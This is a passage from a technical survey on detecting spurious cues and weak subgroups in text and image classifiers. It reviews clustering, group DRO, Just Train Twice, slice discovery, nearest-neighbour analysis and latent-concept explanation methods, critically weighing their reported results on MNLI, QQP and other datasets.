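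Even after a careful recheck, a pair may not have just one correct label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels for 500 MNLI pairs and then to judge whether each explanation supported its label. This separates mistakes from valid disagreements. GPT-4 found the mistakes better than the other automatic methods they tried, but not as well as people did. For QQP, *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (2020) offers a less laborious check. Many questions occur in several pairs, so the labels of some pairs can help infer or correct those of others.

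Tests on images show that a detector can produce many false alarms. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method for finding minority examples in Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background is a spurious cue. The method found 70% of the minority examples, but only 37% of the photos it flagged were minority examples. To calculate such figures for the clusters in MNLI or QQP, someone would first have to decide which cues matter and label the pairs for them.

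### How much the settings matter

Reif and Schwartz chose DeepCluster's settings to make the test as hard as possible. On SST-2, they tried nine values for the number of pseudo-labels and four layers, and kept the combination with the largest drop in accuracy compared with a random subset, so the SST-2 result probably overstates the typical effect. They did not tune the settings again for the other four datasets, so the large declines on MNLI and QQP do not come from picking the largest of many results on those datasets. Because the test is designed to be hard, its scores do not estimate how well a model would do in ordinary use.

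The clusters also vary with the random seed. Over three seeds on SST-2, the average drop was 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.9. With only three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average would extend from about 2 to 31 points. For the main results, Reif and Schwartz formed the clusters only once per dataset. The variation they report for those results, about one point for most scores, comes from retraining the final model and doesn't include variation between clusterings. Anyone comparing two models with this method should repeat the comparison on several clusterings.

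All these experiments used fine-tuned models. Reif and Schwartz left models that learn from a few examples in a prompt for later work. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that newer language models are less easily misled by single cues in NLI, but that their accuracy drops considerably when several cues in one example favour the same wrong answer. A cluster may reflect such a combination, which a challenge set built around one cue would miss.

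## Clustering within each class to find and protect weak subgroups

Ordinary clustering of a fine-tuned model's vectors mostly produces clusters with a single label, so Reif and Schwartz needed an extra round of training to find minority examples. Another approach is to cluster each class separately and look for subgroups where the model makes many errors. If a model uses negation to recognise contradictions, for example, the contradictions without negation should form such a subgroup. The approach comes from medical imaging, and much of the evidence for it still concerns images.

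### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

*Hidden stratification* means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including collapsed lungs. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had one.

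A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The drain is therefore a spurious cue. The model did worse on patients without a drain, who have usually not been treated yet and for whom a diagnosis matters most.

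Clustering could have helped find this subgroup without the review. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the model's vectors for the collapsed-lung cases, with two to five clusters, and looked for a pair of large clusters with very different error rates. In the low-error cluster, 84% had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. Someone would still have had to look at the images to work out what distinguished the two clusters.

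The same procedure failed on a set of bone X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. But the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar shares of images with hardware (29% and 26%) and with degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

### From clusters to a new model

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed GEORGE, a method that finds subgroups and then retrains the model to do better on them. GEORGE first trains a model on the class labels as usual and takes each training example's vector from just before the final layer. It then reduces the number of dimensions, usually with UMAP. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours (here 10) and arranges the points in a few dimensions (here 2) so that linked points stay close together.

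GEORGE clusters the reduced vectors of each class with a Gaussian mixture model. To choose the number of clusters, it tries every value from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average *silhouette*. For a single point, the silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for a point well inside a compact, isolated cluster and negative for a point that is closer to another cluster. For the points 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the average is 0.84 with the clusters {1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}. It falls to 0.44 if 10 becomes a cluster of its own. Unlike the sum of squares in k-means, the silhouette doesn't automatically improve as the number of clusters grows.

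Weak subgroups tend to be small, and Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore *over-clusters* by splitting every cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a separate cluster only if it exceeds a minimum size and its points have a higher silhouette than before the split. This filter limits the number of clusters, which is useful because too many can reduce accuracy. On a set of handwritten digits, accuracy on the worst digit was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with a hundred.

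The final step trains a new model with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), using an algorithm from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) × Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over the *n*_g examples in group *g*. Suppose group A has 90% of the examples and group B has 10%. One model has an average loss of 0.1 on A and 1.0 on B, and another has 0.3 on A and 0.4 on B. Standard training minimizes the overall average loss, which is lower for the first model (0.19 compared with 0.31). Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, which is lower for the second (0.4 compared with 1.0).

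The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each example's effect on the model by its group's weight. GEORGE uses the clusters as groups and selects the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster, so it needs no subgroup labels at any stage.

### Does a weak subgroup have to be visible?

Sohoni and colleagues argue that clustering should work because the final layer computes its answer from an example's vector alone. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of vectors, the model would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, with a larger share of the weaker subgroup on the wrong side of the decision boundary. For two subgroups of equal size with accuracies of 90% and 60%, the weaker one accounts for 80% of the errors.

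The subgroups may still be hard to find. If the weaker one makes up only 5% of the class, it accounts for 17% of the errors at the same accuracies. The two distributions can also overlap so much that there is no gap between them for a clustering algorithm to find. This may have happened with the bone X-rays.

The argument also assumes that accuracy differs between groups on the examples being clustered. GEORGE clusters the training set, and a large network can learn nearly all of its training examples. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI until it stopped improving, its accuracy on the worst group was 99.9% in training but only 65.7% in testing. With almost no training errors, the argument barely applies to the training vectors. Sohoni and colleagues partly avoided this problem on two datasets by strongly penalizing large weights in the first model, which stops it from fitting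 every example.

### GEORGE's results on images

Across four image datasets, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst subgroup by an average of 22% in relative terms, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true subgroup labels. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on the bird photos in Waterbirds, and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. It rose less on handwritten digits, from 93.9% to 95.7%, and did not improve on photos of skin lesions. True subgroup labels did not help with the skin lesions either, so the weak subgroup there may be harder to classify.

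GEORGE made its two largest gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where it reduced each vector to a single number, its position relative to the decision boundary. Clustering by this number mostly separates the examples that the first model got wrong, or nearly got wrong, from the rest. GEORGE used the full procedure, with UMAP and over-clustering, only on the digits and the skin lesions. It gained 1.8 points on the digits and almost nothing on the skin lesions.

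Selecting vectors by silhouette can also pick the wrong ones. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered CelebA using vectors from a network pretrained on a very large image collection, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true labels. But those vectors had a lower silhouette than the ones GEORGE normally uses, so automatic selection would not have chosen them. The silhouette measures how compact and separate the clusters are, but not whether they match the subgroups that matter.

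Clustering can expose a weak subgroup even without retraining. The standard Waterbirds model was 97.3% accurate overall but 76.8% accurate on its worst cluster. This understated the weakness, since accuracy on the worst true subgroup was 63.3%.

### Known groups in MNLI

For text, the evidence covers only parts of this procedure. Group DRO has been tested most directly on MNLI, with groups based on a known cue, negation. Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of negation. A sentence pair counts as having negation if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailments with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

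With early stopping, group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, from 66.0% with standard training, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Without early stopping, group DRO reached only 66.4% on the worst group. A model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so minimising the worst group's loss changes little. Early stopping made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy under standard training, which was 65.7% without it.

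Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler way to give rare groups more influence, training BERT on equal numbers of examples drawn from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for standard training in the same comparison. The model appeared to fit the rarest group extremely well at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this because it lowers a group's weight once that group's loss is low.

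### Using a model's mistakes instead of clusters

Labelling every training example by group takes a lot of work and requires knowing the cue. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) replace the group labels with a model's mistakes. They train a first model briefly and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second model in the standard way, but with several copies of each misclassified example. The first model tends to learn easy cues early, so its mistakes should include many minority examples.

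They compared this method with two others that do not use group labels in training. *CVaR DRO* concentrates on the examples with the highest loss at each step. *Learning from Failure* trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples on which the biased model does poorly. The table shows accuracy in percent on MNLI and on the online comments in CivilComments.

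| Method | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 82.0 | 68.0 | 92.5 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 80.8 | 70.2 | 92.5 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed 95% of the gap between standard training and group DRO on CivilComments, but only 48% on MNLI, where it also lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points. On CivilComments, however, Liu and colleagues found that balancing the two labels did about as well as group DRO. Much of the gain there may therefore come from giving more weight to toxic comments in general, rather than from breaking the link between toxicity and identity groups.

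The make-up of the misclassified examples helps explain the weaker result on MNLI. The second column gives the accuracy of standard training. The third gives each group's share of the first model's mistakes divided by its share of the training data, so 1 means the group was equally common in both.

| Group in MNLI | Accuracy (%) | Relative frequency among mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 67.9 | 2.2 |
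| Contradiction, no negation | 77.0 | 1.35 |
| Entailment, negation | 80.4 | 1.14 |
| Neutral, no negation | 81.8 | 1.07 |
| Entailment, no negation | 86.1 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction, negation | 94.5 | 0.19 |

We would expect this order from a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. But the worst group made up only 2.2% of the mistakes, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The first model misclassified 67% of that group, which implies that it misclassified roughly 30% of all training examples. Most of the extra copies therefore went to examples unrelated to the negation cue.

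Just Train Twice also needs group labels on some validation data. Liu and colleagues used them to choose settings, such as the length of the first training run, by worst-group accuracy. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. They did not report this comparison for text. The labelled set can be small (119 photos were enough for Waterbirds), but someone has to know which cue to label.

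Methods based on hidden representations have had some success on text too. Li and colleagues' method, which compares BERT vectors with class averages, improved worst-group accuracy on MNLI about as much as Just Train Twice did. It does not search for clusters within a class, so it supports GEORGE's approach only indirectly. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the final layer and the rest of the network on different examples, and reports results that compare favourably with group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text benchmarks.

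### Slice discovery for text

Finding weak subgroups is useful even without retraining. A *slice* is a set of examples that share some attribute, and *slice discovery* is the automatic search for slices on which a model is inaccurate. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduced Edisa, a slice discovery method for text, and tested it on nine datasets.

Edisa groups validation examples with a Gaussian mixture model, based on their hidden vectors, the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the difference between the correct answer and those probabilities. If a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second label is correct, the difference is (0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1). Examples with similar content and similar errors tend to share a group. Edisa then assigns new, unlabelled examples to these groups and flags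 those in groups with low accuracy.

The table shows the percentage of flagged test examples that the classifier got wrong. DOMINO is an earlier method developed for images. "Least confident" means flagging the same number of examples as Edisa, starting with the classifier's least confident predictions.

| Classifier and data | Edisa | DOMINO | Least confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average of nine datasets | 63 | 51 | 51 | 31 |
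| RoBERTa, average of nine datasets | 57 | 47 | 50 | 32 |
| ELECTRA, average of nine datasets | 51 | 38 | 47 | 18 |
| BERT, MNLI | 61 | 55 | 61 | 35 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 62 | 47 | 63 | 37 |
| ELECTRA, MNLI | 57 | 31 | 57 | 13 |

On average, Edisa found errors more reliably than confidence did, but on MNLI it had no advantage. For BERT, most of the average gain comes from three sets of online comments that mention gender, race or religion. On those, 75% of the examples Edisa flagged were errors, compared with 49% for confidence. On the other six datasets, the figures were 57% and 52%.

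The classifiers were also unusually weak. Judging by the random column, which estimates their error rates, BERT-large was wrong on about 35% of MNLI pairs, compared with 14% in the experiments of Tu and colleagues. Errors are easier to find when there are more of them, so the ELECTRA results are probably a better guide to well-trained models.

Edisa also misses most errors. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, it flagged 313 of 5,463 test examples for BERT. About 188 of these were errors, or 13% of the total estimated from the random sample.

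To test whether the slices correspond to recognisable features, Hua and colleagues mixed misclassified examples that shared a feature, such as negation, with an equal number of random examples. They then measured how well Edisa gathered the examples sharing the feature into low-accuracy slices. The average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 12 on both MNLI and QQP, but was 68 for mentions of men or women in online comments. The scores may not measure quite what the paper describes, because precision on MNLI was about 8%, while picking examples at random from such a mixture should give at least 50%. It is safer to use the scores to compare Edisa with DOMINO, which scored 10 on MNLI and 11 on QQP.

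Hua and colleagues also describe slices automatically, by testing which of 38 features are significantly more common inside a slice than outside it. This could help describe errors like those a model made on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The model wrongly accepted several sentences with misused prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on". But with 38 features and a 5% significance threshold, one or two features per slice would pass by chance. The features include negation and sentence length but not word overlap, so the method could not identify the best-known shortcut in NLI and paraphrase detection.

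### How training changes the clusters

All these methods depend on how the model arranges its vectors, which varies with how it was trained. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, studied this in image networks trained on broad classes, each made up of several unlabelled subclasses. They clustered the vectors within each class using Ward's method and measured how well the clusters matched the subclasses.

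The clusters matched the subclasses much better when each class had been assembled from unrelated subclasses than when its subclasses naturally belonged together. A network can recognise a natural class by features that its subclasses share, but it probably has to learn unrelated subclasses separately. This is a reason for caution with text, because contradictions with and without "never" may be alike in most other respects and so may not form separate clusters unless the model relies heavily on the word.

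Vision transformers separated the subclasses less well than another common type of image network. BERT is also a transformer, but these experiments do not show whether the result holds for language. The layers where a linear probe best identified the subclasses did not always have the best clusters, so a probe can detect a subgroup that clustering misses.

Repeated training runs matched the true subclasses about equally well but often grouped the images differently, so a weak cluster from one run may not appear in the next. GEORGE's results also varied between runs. It found a cluster rich in the rare digit 8 in 80% of runs, and one dominated by skin lesions that had required a biopsy in 70%. Anyone using such clusters to look for shortcuts in a text classifier should train it several times and give more weight to the subgroups that recur.

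## Neighbouring examples and clusters of words

The clustering methods in the previous sections divide a whole dataset into groups, and a person then has to find out what the examples in each group have in common. One can also start from a single wrong prediction or a single word and look at which examples or words lie near it in the model's vector space.

### The nearest neighbours of an error

Rajani, Krause and colleagues did this for NLI in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, stored its last-layer [CLS] vector for every training pair, and retrieved the training pairs closest to a test pair that BERT had misclassified. Before measuring distances, they rescaled each of the 768 dimensions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which keeps a few widely varying dimensions from dominating the result.

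The training set was a sample of 1,666 SNLI pairs. In one misclassified test pair, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet "are not touching the ground". The correct label is entailment, but BERT predicted contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all four mentioned purple and black. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had linked colour words with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which repeatedly removes random words from an input and uses the changes in the prediction to estimate how much each word matters. LIME ranked the colour words among the most important.

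The colour cue is plausible, but one error and its neighbours are weak evidence for it. SNLI's photo captions often describe people's clothes, so colour words are probably common under every label. Counting these words by label in the 1,666 pairs would show whether there was a correlation with the label for the classifier to learn.

The evidence for a second cue, the word "not", is better. Rajani and colleagues added the counterfactually revised pairs of Kaushik and colleagues, which are SNLI examples that workers had edited to change their labels, to the training data. BERT then classified the jumping-man example correctly, but it predicted a contradiction for a neutral pair that it had previously classified correctly. That pair's hypothesis is that one man is dressed up for a night out "while the other is not". The hypotheses of its nearest neighbours in the new training set all contained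 "not", and most of those pairs were contradictions. LIME also gave "not" the highest weight.

BERT was also 10% less accurate on entailments with negation than after training on the original sample, although the new training set was five times as large. Rajani and colleagues report that the "not" pattern occurs about 37% of the time in the original sample and 60% in the larger one, but they don't define these percentages. "Not" is too rare in captions to appear in 37% of all pairs, so the figures may be the share of pairs with "not" that are contradictions. That would fit Kaushik and colleagues' finding that workers often inserted "no" to create a contradiction.

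The jumping man's four new neighbours are all entailments with a negated hypothesis, such as "The man and woman are not sitting". BERT may therefore have corrected its answer partly because the hypothesis looks like these sentences, rather than because it had learned what jumping implies.

To test whether neighbours affect the model's performance, Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often among the 16 nearest neighbours of other training pairs, then retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. Frequently retrieved pairs are thus more useful than average, perhaps because they are typical of many others. The experiment does not show that the neighbours of a particular error caused it. Testing that would require removing those neighbours, retraining the model and checking whether the error disappears.

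Neighbours can also reveal wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training pairs. For each validation pair, they then found the nearest training pair and flagged it if its label differed from BERT's prediction for the validation pair. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and these made up 73% of all the mislabelled pairs. Real labelling errors are probably harder to find, because they tend to occur in ambiguous pairs.

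Using a vote among neighbouring examples when BERT's confidence was low did little to correct its shortcuts. For a BERT model trained on ANLI, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that test the constituent heuristic rose from 18.2% to 24.6%. Overall HANS accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so the model must have lost about as much on the entailed pairs as it gained on the non-entailed ones.

Anyone using this method has to decide which of the neighbours' shared features are relevant. A shared label means little, because fine-tuning places examples with the same predicted label close together. Four sentences will also usually share some words by chance, so checking a suspected cue requires counting it across the whole training set.

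### How fine-tuning moves words

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, looked at the neighbours of single words. They created correlations in two datasets by removing examples. Every remaining Amazon review containing "book" was positive, and every one containing "movie" was negative. In the other dataset, every remaining online comment containing "people" was toxic.

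They then gave RoBERTa each word in its vocabulary on its own, averaged the vectors from the last layer, and found the words whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction. The table shows some of these neighbours before and after fine-tuning.

| Word | Planted label | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | negative | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
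| book | positive | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |
| people | toxic | women, things, money, person | mostly insults and swear words |

Chew and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a spurious word lose its meaning and move close to words that do express the label. They found a similar pattern when only 80% or 90% of the examples with a planted word had the planted label, and also when no word was planted. In SST-2, 92% of the sentences with "spielberg" are positive, and fine-tuning changed the name's neighbours from words like "spiegel" and "goldberg" to "exquisite" and "remarkable".

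This result may have a simpler explanation. The last layer of a fine-tuned classifier mainly separates inputs by predicted label, and each input here is a single word, so "movie" may lie near "disappointing" just because the model classifies both as negative. If so, running the classifier on each word separately would show much the same thing. The vectors before fine-tuning are also only a rough guide to meaning, since "cook" resembles "book" and "spiegel" resembles "spielberg" mainly in spelling.

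To measure the change, Chew and colleagues define a *spurious score*:

score = (1/*K*) × Σᵢ |*f*(*b*ᵢ) − *f*(*a*ᵢ)|.

Here *b*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the word's *i*-th nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, and *K* is 100. The function *f* is the probability that a reference classifier trained without the planted correlation gives to one label, such as "positive". If a word had only two neighbours, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.1 and 0.2 after, its score would be (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, or 40 on the percentage scale the paper appears to use.

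"Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the biased reviews and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample of the same size. "People" scored 28.7 and 2.8 respectively. "Film", which had no planted correlation, scored 0.03 both times. The score therefore clearly identified the planted words. Comparing neighbours by rank is a weakness, because if two neighbours with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 swap places, the score is 80 even though the neighbourhood contains the same words.

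In practice, there is no unbiased classifier to use as the reference, so Chew and colleagues used the fine-tuned model itself. They took the 50 highest-scoring words in each dataset and asked three people whether each word was causally related to the label. A majority judged between 40% and 53% of the words unrelated, and these counted as correct detections. On SST-2, their method reached 53%, while an earlier method reached 32%.

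These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison with random words. The instructions gave "computer" as an example of an unrelated word, and most English words are no more related to praise or blame than "computer", so a random list could score as well or better. The annotators' judgements are also debatable, since they accepted "not" and "problem" as spurious in film reviews and "flashy" in Amazon reviews.

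A person still has to judge whether a word is a legitimate feature, because its influence on the model doesn't show this. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, a simple classifier of film reviews gave "failure" a smaller weight than "seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films.

### Keeping words near their original meanings

If the problem is that words drift towards a label, limiting the drift should help. Chew and colleagues tried four ways to do this, which they call NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"):

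- freezing the pretrained model and training only the classifier head;
- adding a penalty to the loss when a token's vector points in a different direction from its original one;
- adding a penalty for the squared change in the model's weights;
- freezing the model and training a small set of extra vectors that it receives along with the text (*prompt tuning*).

None of them requires anyone to name the cue. The table shows accuracy in percent on test data with the planted correlation ("biased") and on unbiased test examples that contain a planted word ("robust").

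| Training | Reviews, biased | Reviews, robust | Comments, biased | Comments, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on vectors | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Standard, on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

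The penalty on weights gives the best overall balance. It recovers most of the lost accuracy on both datasets and loses less than two points on the biased data.

Another comparison suggests that the planted words' representations were less damaged than the neighbour lists imply. Chew and colleagues kept the model trained on biased reviews but retrained its classifier head on unbiased ones. Robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 88.9%, closing 84% of the gap to the model trained on unbiased data. The vectors therefore still contained most of the information the classifier needed, as Delbari and Pilehvar found for HANS.

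NFL relies on the pretrained model being free of the correlation, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct biases from pretraining. The experiments also used an easy kind of cue, since a review's sentiment doesn't depend on the word "book" and the classifier loses nothing if the word keeps its pretrained meaning. NFL may help less with word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and cannot be found in any one word's vector.

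### Clusters of words in context

A word can mean different things in different sentences, and a single vector per word can't capture this. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, therefore clustered the vectors of words in context. They took BERT's vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences in news text and sorted them into 1,000 clusters with Ward's method. Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters and found 87% of those meaningful. For example, BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used as amounts of money. One cluster grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", a stereotype that a classifier built on BERT could pick up.

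Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, turned these clusters into explanations of single predictions. Their method, LACOAT, works in four steps:

1. It clusters the training set's word and [CLS] vectors with Ward's method. To limit the cost, it leaves out words that occur fewer than five times and samples 20 occurrences of each remaining word.
2. It finds the words that drove a prediction with *integrated gradients*. This method increases the input vectors from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up each word's effect on the output.
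3. A linear classifier assigns the vectors of those words to the clusters from the first step.
4. ChatGPT receives the input and the contents of the matching cluster, and describes what they have in common.

In the last layer, the most important "word" for sentiment is usually [CLS], so the explanation consists of training sentences with similar [CLS] vectors. This is much like a nearest-neighbour search, except that the groups are fixed in advance. The assignment of vectors to clusters is imprecise. In a test on film reviews, the linear classifier chose the correct cluster out of 400 for 68% of BERT's last-layer vectors, though the correct one was among its top five choices 94% of the time.

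Four annotators judged the explanations of 50 predictions, 22 of which were wrong. They saw a relation between the input and the cluster in 48 cases, and the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17, and the model's prediction was wrong in just one of those. Reading the cluster is therefore a better way to understand errors than relying on the description.

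"Helped" here means the annotators felt they understood the prediction. In 380 of the 400 sentiment clusters in RoBERTa's last layer, at least 90% of the members came from reviews with one label. A cluster of positive sentences may seem to explain a positive prediction even if it reveals nothing about why the model made it.

Yu and colleagues also tested the clusters by changing the model's vectors. They averaged the vectors in the cluster that best matched a prediction, subtracted this average from RoBERTa's [CLS] vector, and let the model classify the result. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed.

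| Task | Cluster average | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 46.4 | 0.1 |
| Film reviews | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| MNLI | 8.8 | 0.6 |

The clusters contain information that affects the prediction, but much of it may be the label. If nearly all the examples in a cluster are positive, their average points towards "positive", and subtracting it pushes the model towards "negative" whatever else the examples have in common. A random vector is a weak control because it has almost no component in that direction. The average of a different cluster with the same label would be a better control.

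Yu and colleagues suggest only one spurious cue in their detailed results for toxicity and MNLI. RoBERTa had classified a friendly comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic, and the matching cluster contained many insults. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that the model had learned to associate religion and culture with toxicity. This hypothesis fits what other researchers have found for identity groups, but it is based on a single comment, and nobody counted or removed the terms.

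The LACOAT paper names no cue for MNLI. In its example of a correctly predicted contradiction, ChatGPT described the pairs in the cluster as showing "semantic incongruity", which is little more than another name for contradiction. The paper acknowledges that people find it difficult to see how the MNLI clusters relate to the predictions. With BERT, none of the 400 clusters in the last layer was dominated by a single label. LACOAT has thus not yet exposed the known shortcuts in NLI, and anyone using it there would have to work out largely on their own what the pairs in a cluster share.

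### Replacements for costly clustering

Ward's method takes a lot of time and memory with many words because it compares every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion distances, which take up 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with VQLC, which learns a *codebook* of 400 vectors. A small network transforms each hidden vector, VQLC assigns the result to the nearest codebook entry, and a second network approximates the original vector from that entry alone. Each entry gradually moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. This resembles k-means, but VQLC also learns the space in which it measures distances.

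The table shows the time and memory each method needed for vectors from film reviews.

| Method | Vectors | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACOAT | 100,000 | 3.5 hours | – |
| LACOAT | 200,000 | – | 229 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| VQLC | 500,000 | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |

LACOAT failed on larger datasets. VQLC's advantage over k-means is less important, because VQLC saves memory by processing the data in small batches, which some versions of k-means can also do.

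Yu and colleagues compared the quality of the clusters by removing the matching cluster's direction from the vector the model uses for its answer and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. VQLC had the largest effect in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For RoBERTa, the three methods were nearly equal (0.726, 0.722 and 0.718 on news topics). The differences were clearer for Llama 2, where VQLC scored 0.123 on toxicity, compared with 0.080 for LACOAT and 0.050 for k-means. Three language models also ranked the clusters as explanations and put VQLC first in 8 of the 12 combinations.

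Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used a codebook to predict a model's later-layer vectors from those of an earlier layer. People shown word clouds of the resulting groups correctly identified the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary clusters. Identifying the prediction is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation seems helpful.

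The test of removing a group's direction had mixed results. The codebook method lowered accuracy most in 5 of 12 combinations, and ordinary clustering did so in 3. With RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell to 6%. With only two labels, a classifier that had lost the relevant information would still be right about half the time, so the edit must have reversed nearly every answer. A large drop in accuracy is therefore a doubtful measure of how well a group captures a concept.

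Both codebook methods make clustering larger datasets practical. Neither team tested its method on NLI or a planted shortcut, so a person still has to read each group, name the cue and check whether it is spurious.

### Clustering maps of word importance

The vectors in these methods represent everything the model has computed about a text, including its topic and the predicted label. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, instead clustered texts by the words that mattered most to the model. They measured a word's importance, or *salience*, by how strongly a small change in its input vector would affect BERT's prediction. They represented each text as a list with one position for every token in BERT's vocabulary, which held the salience values of the text's five most important tokens and zeros everywhere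 else. They grouped these lists with k-means, so texts ended up together if the model had relied on the same words.

They first tested this on film-review sentences from SST-2 with a planted shortcut. Two special words determined the label only when they appeared together. K-means with three clusters put all 227 sentences containing the shortcut, and no others, in one cluster. Clustering the [CLS] vectors worked equally well, so the shortcut was too easy to find for this test to distinguish the two methods.

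The two kinds of clustering gave different results on real reviews. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from IMDB, a website about films, that BERT had classified as negative. In one of five clusters, the most important tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". The reviews in this cluster contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the label. Ratings like this appeared in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. For each kind of clustering, the table shows the cluster with the highest share of such reviews.

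| Clustered by | Share of the cluster with a rating | Share of all ratings in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance | 98% | 50% |
| [CLS] vector | 12% | 58% |

Since 10% of the whole sample had a rating, the [CLS] cluster was hardly better than a random selection. Most of the reviews that the salience cluster missed had at most one digit among their five most important tokens. The model probably relied less on the rating in those reviews, so leaving them out may be correct.

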